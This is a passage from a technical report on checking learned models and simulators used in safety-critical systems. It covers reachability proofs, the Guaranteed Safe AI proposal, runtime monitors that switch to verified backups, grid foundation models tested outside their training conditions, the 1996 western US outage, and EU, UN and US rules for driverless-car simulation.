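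Better tools describe a set by its centre and a list of shared uncertainties, so the two $d$ terms partly cancel, as they should. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses these sets, called zonotopes, to check networks alone and inside a control loop. The bounds are still somewhat loose because every ReLU that could be either zero or positive adds a new uncertainty. Splitting the starting set tightens the bounds, but dividing each of six variables into ten ranges gives a million pieces.

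Engineers can avoid long rollouts by finding a set of safe states that the system never leaves. If they prove that one step from any state in the set always leads to another state in the set, a system that starts there stays safe for all time. The competition includes such problems for control systems with two to six state variables, whereas GraphCast, the weather model from the section on inspection, keeps about 21 million numbers at its halfway point.

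All these results describe the learned model, and the real tank may behave differently. To cover the real tank's behavior, the analyst has to enlarge each set by the model's largest one-step error before computing the next. These enlargements build up over the rollout, as in the earlier error bound. A conformal margin can replace the largest error, but the actual error may sometimes exceed it. Keeping the total chance of this to at most 5% over 100 steps, divided equally among them, allows a 0.05% chance per step, which requires at least 1,999 calibration cases.

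Image-based systems are even harder to verify. Mao and colleagues chose a statistical method partly because closed-loop verification requires an explicit model with few variables and, for camera systems, a detailed model of perception as well.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making proof the basis of AI safety in general. In its design, a world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the tank, the specification could be that the chance of an overflow in any year stays below one in 10,000.

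The world model should preferably not be a black box, because the proof depends on it, although the system under test can remain one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide, and place a trained black-box simulator just above having no world model. Causal models that human experts have audited and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher. By this ranking, most of the learned models in the previous sections would be a weak foundation for a guarantee. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes improving them by having an agent learn a predictive model and simultaneously build a simpler symbolic version for the verifier, with a measurable error between the two.

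The obvious objection is that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world, which may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000, that is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The formula is sound, but establishing a very small $\epsilon$ takes as much real testing as validating a simulator for rare failures.

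They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may hold for the highly capable systems they are most worried about, but it doesn't help with a grid controller, which can cause a blackout through error alone.

The most convincing defense of verifying a system against a world model is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then dispute an assumption or monitor it during operation. Where people are too unpredictable to model accurately, the model can list what they might do and the verifier can check every case. For example, the model can allow a train driver any reaction time from one to five seconds, and the verifier can check the whole range. This defense works for a model with named parts, but a black-box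 model's assumptions are implicit in its weights and training data, where nobody can dispute them.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this idea through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which Dalrymple led at first. One branch was to build a language and platform for formal world models, specifications and proofs, and another was to develop the machine learning to use them. In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the main phase of the machine-learning work. The programme's leadership already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, and expected general-purpose AI models to acquire many of the needed abilities soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). The verification competition offers some support for that expectation. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code,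 and the organisers list no incorrect answers for it.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme and has published a revised plan. ARIA describes a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in actual use, and it accepts further proposals every quarter. These applications are easier to verify than a railway. A program's code defines almost completely what it will do, so a proof about the code is close to a proof about the product, whereas a train's behaviour also depends on physical parts that wear out, such as brakes.

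### A backup that takes over

Runtime assurance limits the damage the complex controller can do without proving that controller safe. A monitor tracks a few measured quantities and, when they approach a limit, switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. Wang and colleagues also list shielding, a related defence that checks the controller's individual actions. A shield on the tank might block only the valve settings that could lead to an overflow.

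The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. For the tank, the backup opens the valve fully. Let $L$ be the measured level, $e$ the largest sensor error, $r$ the fastest possible rise with the valve closed, $\Delta t$ the time until the next reading, and $a$ the rate at which the opening valve slows the rise. The monitor should switch if

$$L + e + r\,\Delta t + \frac{r^2}{2a} \ge L_{\max}.$$

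The third term allows for water that arrives before the monitor checks again, and the last for water that arrives while the valve is opening. Suppose the sensor is accurate to 1 centimetre, the water can rise at most 8 centimetres a minute, and the valve takes a minute to reach its full effect of 10 centimetres a minute. With one reading a minute, the margin is 1 + 8 + 3.2, or about 12 centimetres. The backup must then take over at about 3.08 metres to protect a brim at 3.20, so the planner can't fill the tank to 3.15 as the operators wanted. With a reading every second, the margin shrinks to a little over 4 centimetres, and the planner can use almost all of the space the operators wanted.

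This safeguard works however badly the planner or its world model behaves, provided the engineers' assumptions hold. If a burst main raises the water by 12 centimetres a minute, the fully open valve can't keep up and no switching point is early enough. The monitor also needs its own sensor, because it will never switch if it relies on the sensor link that froze at 3.00 metres.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a monitor also check for signs that the world model has become unreliable. On the tank, the monitor could compare each predicted level with the next reading and hand over control after several errors larger than the conformal margin. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods are easier to verify, partly because the reachable sets have less time to widen.

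### Missed alarms and false ones

Suppose a monitor on the railway checks 100,000 stops a year, of which ten are dangerous. It catches 99% of the dangerous stops and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. On average, it will miss one dangerous stop every ten years, but it will trigger about 1,000 unnecessary emergency stops a year, roughly 100 for every dangerous stop. Each unnecessary emergency stop delays the trains behind and may throw standing passengers to the floor. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to override the monitor or ask the supplier to make it less sensitive.

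If the monitor estimates a probability of danger $p$, and a missed danger costs $C_m$ and a false alarm $C_f$, switching is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should switch whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%. Its estimate of that probability therefore has to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. The average margin for the racing car was 9 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 5%.

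The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the planner. If it did so as soon as the water fell a millimetre below the switching point, the planner might close the valve and trigger another switch a moment later. Engineers usually set the return point well inside the safe range or require a person to approve the return.

### When stopping is not safe

The operator can make the tank safe by draining it. Most trains can stop, although stopping in a burning tunnel may be more dangerous than driving on. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a self-driving car in motion, so the system needs a backup that can bring the car to a safe state. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and shutting it down would cause the blackout that the safeguard is supposed to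 prevent.

In such systems, the backup has to keep the service running more cautiously. It is harder to verify than a backup that only opens a valve, because it must handle whatever situation the failed controller leaves behind. It may also have to take over in the worst conditions, since the storm that makes a learned forecast fail can also bring down power lines. Grid operators could return to a slower physics-based simulator and keep larger reserves until the weather clears. But this works only if the utility has kept the simulator up to date and its staff in practice, and if the reserves are available when the monitor switches to the backup.

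## Power grids

Grid operators use physics-based simulators to calculate power flow, which is the voltages and currents across a network, and also for optimal power flow and transient stability. Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that keep all voltages and lines within their limits. A transient stability simulation shows whether the generators stay synchronized in the seconds after a fault, such as a lightning strike on a line.

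A small example shows why the answers are hard to guess. Suppose a power station supplies one town through a long line without resistance. The town draws no reactive power, the part of the flow that swings back and forth each cycle and supports the voltage without delivering energy. The town's voltage, as a fraction of the station's, is then

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - p^2}}{2}},$$

where $p$ is the town's demand as a fraction of the most the line can deliver. At half the maximum demand the voltage is 97%. At 90% of the maximum it is 85%, and at the maximum it is 71%. Beyond that the equations have no solution, and a real grid would suffer a voltage collapse.

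A real grid has thousands of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers meet, and the equations for all of them have to hold at once. The standard method, Newton–Raphson, starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly. A grid with 1,000 lines can lose two of them in 499,500 ways, so a planner checking each pair for every hour of a year would need about 4.4 billion calculations, or some 500 days at a hundredth of a second each. Engineers therefore often use a faster approximation called DC power flow, which ignores reactive power and treats every voltage as normal. In the example, however, it would put the town's voltage at 100% right up to the collapse.

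### What learned models offer

A grid foundation model is a surrogate that developers train on many grids, hoping it will also work on new ones. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) presents one from the open-source GridFM project, whose contributors include IBM, Hydro-Québec and Brookhaven. The paper reports that the model computes power flow up to 30 times as fast as Newton–Raphson and optimal power flow up to 81 times as fast as a standard solver. For power flow on large grids, the model balances supply and demand about as well as the DC approximation does. It takes twice as long, but it also computes the voltages that the approximation omits.

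Such speedups need careful reading because, as Puech and colleagues point out, many published comparisons run the learned model on a graphics processor and the conventional solver on a single processor core. They also consider it an advantage that GENCO always returns an estimate of the grid's present state, even when the classical method fails to converge. That helps an operator who would otherwise have no estimate, but GENCO doesn't give the warning that a failure to converge provides.

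### New lines, heavy loads and unfamiliar grids

In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three public models, GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM, outside their training conditions. Their baseline was the DC shortcut, since a learned model that does worse than the shortcut has little use.

After researchers trained GENCO further on solved cases from a 118-bus test grid, removing lines raised its error by a factor of up to 5.5, and adding one raised it by a factor of up to 20. Even then, its error was lower than the shortcut's. Error on the altered grid stopped falling after 10,000 solved cases, so more training data did not close the gap with the original grid.

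Jolotia and Pareek offer an explanation based on the DC equations. In these, a matrix $B_0$ relates the voltage angles to the power entering the grid at each bus. Removing a line subtracts a term from the matrix and adding one adds a term:

$$B_{\text{removed}} = B_0 - b\,aa^{\top}, \qquad B_{\text{added}} = B_0 + b\,aa^{\top}.$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the line and $a$ marks the buses at its ends. Any average of weakened grids is at most as strong as the intact grid, so a model trained only on the intact grid and on outages has to extrapolate when somebody builds a line. Planners may need to study the effect of a new line when they want to connect a data centre.

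A test of GridSFM showed that a summary score can miss large violations of generator limits. After researchers added one heavily loaded short line to a 2,000-bus grid, the average amount by which the nearest generators exceeded their reactive power limits rose from 23% to 482% of their range. The error in generation cost, the measure GridSFM's developers report, stayed at 1.1%.

LUMINA does not take line resistance or reactance as inputs, so its answer stayed the same when the researchers lengthened a group of lines. Its generator settings were five times as accurate as the shortcut's at the original length, but 1.8 times worse at six times that length. An operator who didn't know the true solution could still check whether LUMINA's answer balances supply and demand, but that check gave the same result at every length.

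Under heavy loads, the models had to predict the steep part of the voltage curve. The training data reached about 1.25 times normal load, but the 118-bus grid could carry between 2.45 and 3.43 times normal load. At that limit, the further-trained GENCO's errors were roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than in its training range. GridSFM was more accurate than the shortcut up to the limit of the 2,000-bus grid, but it also returned answers beyond the limit, where no valid solution exists.

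Similarity to the training grids was a poor guide to the models' accuracy on unseen grids. LUMINA's error was 17 times the shortcut's on a grid whose size and four other properties all lay within its training range. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports a similar failure for another model, whose predictions on an unseen 2,000-bus grid were orders of magnitude worse without further training. Training that model on 5% of the data available for the grid made it nearly as accurate as one trained on all the data. A utility can therefore adapt a foundation model with fairly little data, but it needs a conventional solver to produce the examples and may need new examples whenever the grid changes.

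Benchmarks are starting to include harder cases. *PFΔ* (2025) varies loads, generator settings and network layout at the same time, and includes cases close to the point where no solution exists. A utility can use the learned model's answer only as the first guess for an exact solver, which then either converges or reports failure. The utility still gets the solver's warning but loses some of the learned model's speed.

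### Predicting the seconds after a fault

In a stability study, the unstable cases matter most and are usually the rarest in the data. In *Learned Graph Bases for Neural Operators on Power-System Transients*, Bhattacharva and Bagchi (2026) trained networks to predict 4.5 seconds of generator angles, frequencies and voltages after a simulated fault on a 48-generator model of the north-eastern North American grid. They measured error relative to the size of the true signal, so a network that predicted zero everywhere would score 1.

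On transmission lines where no training fault had occurred, the networks' average error was about 0.05. Another test included 41 cases from a heavily loaded grid, 31 of them unstable, but the training data contained no heavily loaded cases. The error there was at least 0.83 for every network, so the predictions were nearly worthless. When the training data included heavily loaded cases, the error on 11 new ones fell to about 0.2.

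Two of the networks' predictions differed much more on the heavily loaded cases than on the normal ones. When this difference was averaged over three training runs, a single threshold could flag all 41 heavily loaded cases and none of the 159 normal ones. An operator would have to choose the threshold before seeing the results, and even flagging all 41 is compatible with missing about 7% of future heavily loaded cases. The alarm is still usable in a control room because it doesn't require knowing the true outcome.

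Other developers report better performance on severe faults. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) tested its model, Uni-TSA, on a 39-bus grid that lost two or three components at once, after training it without such faults. The model's error on unstable cases rose by less than 0.01, while competing models failed badly. *LLaTSA* (2026), which adapts a large language model to the task, reports a balanced accuracy of 96.8% across several grids and operating conditions, compared with 84.9% for Uni-TSA. If LLaTSA's error rate is the same for stable and unstable cases, it would still classify 32 of every 1,000 unstable cases as stable.

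*Predicting Power-System Dynamic Trajectories with Foundation Models* (2026) aims to forecast the response of an unfamiliar grid from a short stretch of measurements, so utilities would not have to share their data. Its tests, like those of the other models, use simulated faults. If the simulator's physics is wrong, the learned model will reproduce the error.

### Guarantees for the worst case

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath et al., 2025) used the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound how far a network's answers could violate the grid's limits. It compared two designs on grids of 57 to 793 buses. In the first, a network predicts generator settings and a conventional solver calculates the rest of the grid's state. This design ran 40 to 140 times as fast as the full optimisation. In the second, a network predicts every voltage directly, which ran 6,780 to 60,397 times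 as fast.

The faster network doesn't guarantee that supply matches demand. On the largest grid the total was right to within about 1–3%, but the match at individual loads was much worse. Small voltage errors can also produce huge errors in current. On a line with a reactance of 0.0002 in the engineers' scaled units, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of

$$\frac{0.01}{0.0002} = 50,$$

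where 1 would be an ordinary full-size current. However, the verifier can trace the direct network's answer through to every voltage and line flow. It can't do that for the slower design, because the conventional solver stands in between.

α,β-CROWN answers only whether a violation can exceed a given size. The researchers therefore repeatedly halved the range of possible sizes, and treated a timeout as a failure to prove the limit. In 5,000 test cases on the 793-bus grid, the direct network broke a voltage limit by at most 1% of normal voltage. The best guarantee the verifier could give was 53 times normal voltage. No real grid would get there, and much of that figure probably comes from loose bounds, but it shows how little the clean test results proved.

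Giraud and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty on its guaranteed worst-case violation. This bound fell from 53 times normal voltage to 0.35 times, although the worst violation in the test cases rose from 1% to 5%. On the 57-bus grid, this training eliminated line overloads. A 35% excess would still be far too much for a working grid, as Giraud and colleagues more or less concede. The guarantees also cover only loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values on one fixed network, so they do not extend to a new line or an unusually hot day.

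### 10 August 1996

Conventional simulators also need checking against measurements. On 10 August 1996, a 500-kilovolt line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and shorted. Its power shifted to neighbouring lines, and voltages fell. About five minutes later, two more lines failed, and faulty protection equipment began disconnecting 13 generators at the McNary plant. Power started to swing back and forth between regions, and a little over a minute later the grid was breaking into four islands. About 7.5 million customers lost electricity.

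In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the same sequence of events using the standard planning model, which the region's utilities had assembled from their own data. In the simulation, the swings died away and the grid remained stable.

Engineers describe such swings by a damping ratio $\zeta$. Each swing is larger than the one before by a factor of

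$$e^{-2\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}},$$

so a positive ratio makes the swings shrink and a negative one makes them grow. The recordings showed a ratio near zero at first and −7.62% shortly before the breakup, when each swing was about 60% larger than the last and took 4.6 seconds.

The engineers traced the difference to particular parts of the model. The simulated frequency had dropped only 60% as far as the real one because the model assumed that large steam plants would quickly raise their output, but many did not. With that response removed from the model, the simulated frequency closely matched the real one. The model also left out the automatic controls that had raised output at three hydroelectric plants and put more load on the stressed lines. It overestimated how long plants on the lower Columbia could support the voltage.

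A direct-current line to southern California was adding to the swings. In the planning model, the line carried constant power, but its real converters hit their limits whenever the voltage dipped, which made its power oscillate as well. The engineers therefore had to model the controls in much more detail.

After all these changes, the simulated swings still died away too readily. The remaining correction concerned the customers. The model treated demand in the Northwest and Canada as a simple constant current, but on that day much of it came from air conditioners and irrigation pumps. Once the engineers had represented these as electric motors, the simulation came close to the recordings:

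| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Corrected simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After automatic controls raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the breakup | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

A good fit to one event can be misleading, especially because the engineers adjusted the loads to improve it. But they also checked the average voltages, the behaviour of each converter and the timing of the swings in different parts of the grid, which makes a lucky match less likely. Knowing the mechanism also let them identify fixes. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the region's transmission, later improved the controls of the direct-current line and added equipment to support the voltage.

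With a black-box surrogate, the engineers would have seen the same gap between forecast and recording, but they would have had no steam-plant setting to correct. Retraining on the recording might have closed the gap without revealing the cause. Readable parameters made it possible to repair the planning model, but anyone with access could have read them before the outage, and planners still relied on the model until a measurement exposed the errors.

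### The duty to compare models with reality

After the outage, the western grid's coordinating council required power plants to run baseline performance tests and update them every five years. The results were used directly in model validation, according to CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) report expressed doubt that voluntary reliability organisations could sustain such technical work when outside utility staff did most of it.

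Congress made reliability standards enforceable in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. One standard, MOD-033, requires planners to compare their models with the recorded behaviour of the grid at least once every 24 months. The 1996 outages are the first example listed in NERC's white paper on model validation.

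Grid models have to be checked against measurements repeatedly because grids change. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) warns that models "drift" from the real system as new loads and generators arrive, and that many small discrepancies can add up to a large one. In its validation procedure, engineers choose a suitable disturbance, reconstruct the state of the grid just before it, and simulate what followed. They could test a learned surrogate the same way.

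Validating a grid model depends on good recordings of real disturbances, and the recordings of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 were incomplete. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. The investigators had too few phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings many times a second, to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout. Installing more of these instruments would help with model validation, because engineers need recorded oscillations to compare with simulated ones.

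Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that its daily calculations assumed every generator would meet its legal obligations. It says some generation disconnected when it should not have and other plants broke the voltage-control rules. Red Eléctrica had an interest in blaming the generators, and ENTSO-E's list of causes is longer. But if the assumption was false, even perfect equations would have given the wrong answer, and a learned surrogate trained on those calculations would inherit the same assumption.

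### A black box that operators already accept

Solar farms, wind farms and batteries usually feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose response to a fault depends largely on software. Manufacturers keep that software secret, so for detailed studies they often supply a compiled model that planners can run but not read. Planners accept it because a generic model with published equations may leave out the protection settings that determine whether a plant stays connected.

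Planners test a closed inverter model by connecting it to a simple simulated grid, imposing a voltage dip, a change in frequency or a weaker connection, and checking that the response is stable and plausible. A stronger test is to compare the model's response with that of a real inverter under the same disturbance.

These tests have failed to screen out some inaccurate models. On 4 June 2022 a disturbance near Odessa, Texas, cut 2,555 megawatts of generation, including 1,711 megawatts from solar plants. NERC investigated this and similar events and found that the models supplied for the plants often failed to reproduce how the plants had tripped. A model that passes its tests can still be wrong about a plant if technicians have installed settings there that differ from those in the model. In May 2025 NERC issued an alert at its highest level about the performance and modelling of inverter-based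 plants.

FERC had already responded in October 2023 with Order No. 901, which directed NERC to write standards for inverter-based plants on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance during disturbances. The order set deadlines in November of 2024, 2025 and 2026, with the model-validation standards due in 2025 and those for planning and operational studies in 2026. In July 2025, FERC approved requirements for plants to stay connected through disturbances. All the standards are to be in force by 2030, more than seven years after the Odessa event.

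The precedent supports using a model that the operator can't inspect, provided someone keeps comparing it with the equipment. It applies only partly to learned surrogates. An inverter's manufacturer can open the code, find a wrong setting and correct it, but the developer of a neural network may be no more able than the customer to explain an error. The closed inverter model also describes a single device, which engineers can test on a bench, whereas they can't put a whole grid through a fault to check a surrogate's prediction.

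### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using AI in the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice covers all critical infrastructure and is voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act's binding rules for safety components in electricity supply.

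The agencies first ask operators to consider whether an established, simpler technology would do the job. If not, operators should test the AI on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in service, including real hardware, before using it in the working plant. They should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They should also set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual operation, and train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors.

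The agencies' advice on explanation is softer. They list opacity as a risk because it makes errors hard to diagnose and systems hard to audit, and they want operators to explore interpretable models "where possible". But they consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. They are firmer about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. That warning is relevant to LLaTSA, a stability tool built on a language model, although the agencies worry mainly about fabricated answers and LLaTSA outputs predicted trajectories rather than text.

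A threshold for returning to conventional methods works only if the utility can tell that the AI has failed. LUMINA's answer looked the same however long the lines became, so a monitor that watched only the model's output would not have detected the failure. A utility could run a conventional power flow on every answer it intends to act on. The slower of Giraud and colleagues' designs already includes that calculation and still produces a result at least 40 times as fast as the full optimisation.

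## Road, rail and air transport

A utility can check a learned grid model by running a conventional power flow on the same case, but there is no equation for how a cyclist will respond to a driverless car. A company that tests driverless cars in a learned simulator therefore has to compare the simulator with real drives, and vehicle regulators have detailed rules for that comparison. Aviation authorities are writing rules for learned components on board aircraft, while railways mostly keep such components away from the equipment that prevents collisions.

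### Generated streets

Waymo (2026) announced its world model in February. An engineer gives the model a recorded drive, a road layout or a written description, and it generates what the car's cameras and lidar would register while driving through the scene. (Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses.) The engineer can add road users, change the traffic lights or turn a sunny noon into a snowy night. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulated drive.

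According to Waymo, most driving simulators are trained only on the developer's own road recordings. Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can generate things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. After further training, it can also generate matching lidar data, but this data is hard to check for unusual scenes. The camera image is not enough to check it against, because a toy elephant 5 metres away and a real one 50 metres away can fill the same part of the image but would produce very different lidar distances. Waymo presumably also has few real lidar scans of elephants for comparison.

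Engineers also use the model to find out what would have happened if a car had driven differently. Simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene show visible faults when the simulated route strays too far from the real one, because the cameras never recorded the scene from there. Waymo's model fills in the missing views, but the recording also doesn't show how other people would have reacted to the different route. Suppose a car yielded to a cyclist, and an engineer wants to know whether it could safely have gone first. If the simulated cyclist brakes after half a second and a real one would have taken 1.5 seconds, at 15 kilometres an hour the real cyclist would have come about 4 metres closer than in the simulation.

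Waymo describes its simulations as highly realistic and expects them to create a more rigorous safety benchmark. Its announcement supports the claim of realism with sample clips but includes no measurements of how closely simulated drives match real ones. The nearly 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven autonomously are evidence of how the cars perform, but they don't show whether the simulator is accurate.

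The British company Wayve began its series of driving models with *GAIA-1* (2023). As Oh explains, GAIA-1 represents the scene as a sequence of tokens, and a transformer predicts future tokens one at a time. A separate decoder turns them into video. *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024), a survey, reports that GAIA-1 was trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. Users could control the output only through text and driving actions, which limits testing because traffic must also follow a fixed structure of lanes and rules. GAIA-2 added controllable views that are consistent across several cameras. Wayve presented GAIA-3 in December 2025 as a tool for evaluating driving systems.

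*World Models* calls it an open question whether realistic video improves a car's planning or merely provides more training data. In 2025 Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless trucks, claimed that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, based on a comparison of real and simulated driving. This is the company's own figure, and a single percentage can hide large errors in a few dangerous scenes.

### What the simulator has to get right

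How realistic the images look matters less than how the driving software responds to them. Suppose a car at 50 kilometres an hour detects a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs

$$v t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so it has 2 metres to spare. Now suppose that in real rain, spray delays the detection by 0.3 seconds. The car travels another 4.2 metres before it brakes, and hits the pedestrian at about 18 kilometres an hour. If the simulated spray looks right but is slightly too easy to see through, the simulator turns a collision into a pass.

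A developer can measure this error without understanding the simulator's internals. It can record real scenes not used to train the simulator, recreate them in the simulator, run the same driving software on the recordings and the recreations, and compare when the software first detects each pedestrian. Separate tests can compare braking and the reactions of other road users. The comparison is especially important if the developer also trains its driving software in that simulator, because the software and the simulator could then share an error.

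### The credibility assessment

Before a manufacturer can sell a vehicle in the EU, an authority must confirm that the design meets the rules, a step called type approval. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the conditions for type approval of fully automated vehicles. It allows simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulation toolchain is credible. The same credibility assessment applies to every kind of simulator, including learned ones.

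| Factor | What the manufacturer has to show | What is harder with a learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Management | What changed in each release, and which version produced each result | Retraining can change every response at once |
| Team | That the people who validate and use the simulator are competent | Few people have experience of validating such models |
| Description | What the simulator can do, what it leaves out and where it applies | Nobody chose or listed everything the model leaves out |
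| Data | Where the validation data came from and what they cover | The model may have seen the same footage in training |
| Verification, validation and uncertainty | That the software meets its specification, matches reality and has known margins of error | There are no governing equations to check |

A manufacturer that relies on outside products also has to explain why it trusts them. A company that adapts a general video model would therefore need to justify trusting a component that another developer trained on a huge collection of videos. The data rules focus on the data used to validate a simulator, which made sense when engineers wrote the simulator's equations themselves. An assessor of a learned simulator should also ask for its training data.

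The regulation requires validation by "correlation of the outcome with physical tests". A high correlation coefficient would not be enough. If the simulated stopping distances are 20, 30 and 40 metres and the real ones are 25, 35 and 45, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 5 metres too short. The manufacturer should report the differences and use them to set a safety margin. For example, if the simulator overstated the gap to a pedestrian by up to 60 centimetres in paired tests, the manufacturer could count every simulated stop that leaves a gap of less than 60 centimetres as a failure.

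The assessment ends by defining the conditions in which the authority will accept simulated results. The authority could accept a learned simulator for rain on ordinary streets, because engineers can film rain and repeat the same manoeuvres on a wet test track. It could hardly accept one for tornadoes, though simulated tornadoes might still expose faults in the driving software.

Even a credible simulator cannot replace the regulation's physical tests. The authority chooses the test parameters and conducts or witnesses the tests. In one test, a pedestrian target crosses the lane at 5 kilometres an hour. In another, the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more. A third checks for needless braking, because a car that brakes hard for every small branch would be dangerous to follow. If the manufacturer simulated each test before the authority ran it, the results would also independently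 check the simulator.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives further guidance on the credibility assessment. The rules originally applied to small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) lifted that limit first for cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres an hour, but did not change the credibility rules.

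### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a different group of countries, including the United States and China, and binds manufacturers only once a country puts it into national law.

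GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the global technical regulation. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They must also submit a safety case and monitor the vehicles after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that no single performance figure determines whether a vehicle is safe enough. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

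The UN rules treat simulation much as the EU does. According to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft text requires manufacturers to document a simulator's scope, limitations, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. rFpro sells simulation software, so it has an interest in presenting simulation as indispensable. Explaining these differences may be the hardest requirement to meet with a learned simulator, because its developer may know, for example, that an error appears only in heavy spray but not know why.

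Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from another vendor, emphasises that miles driven count as evidence under Regulation 185 only if the manufacturer shows which conditions they covered. An engineer who divides the operating conditions into 10 speed ranges, 5 kinds of weather, 4 light levels and 6 road types gets 1,200 combinations, which a simulator can cover in an afternoon. Full coverage shows that the engineer tested every listed combination, but not that the simulator was accurate for any of them.

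Regulators have not settled how accurate a simulator must be. France's report on a May 2026 workshop lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points still to be agreed for virtual testing across UN vehicle rules (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026). The European Commission has proposed guidance that would let an assessor run confirmatory tests in simulation, provided they fall within the toolchain's scope and capability.

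In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the proposal, Japan cited limited visibility into the model's decisions and difficulty reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. The working group that would draft any amendments has until January 2029. A Dutch proposal from the same month would have authorities audit how a company manages its data, training and model changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would suit developers who retrain often, but a sound process does not guarantee that a particular retrained model is still accurate in road spray.

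### American and British rules

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no authority approves a simulator in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has studied how 81 of its standards could apply to automated vehicles. Most concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and none covers how well an automated system handles traffic in general.

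NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft global regulation and on how it might relate to future domestic action. On 31 July 2026 it also opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. For now, a learned simulator does not have to pass any federal test. A company will more likely have to defend its simulator to a state that issues driverless permits, or to investigators after a crash.

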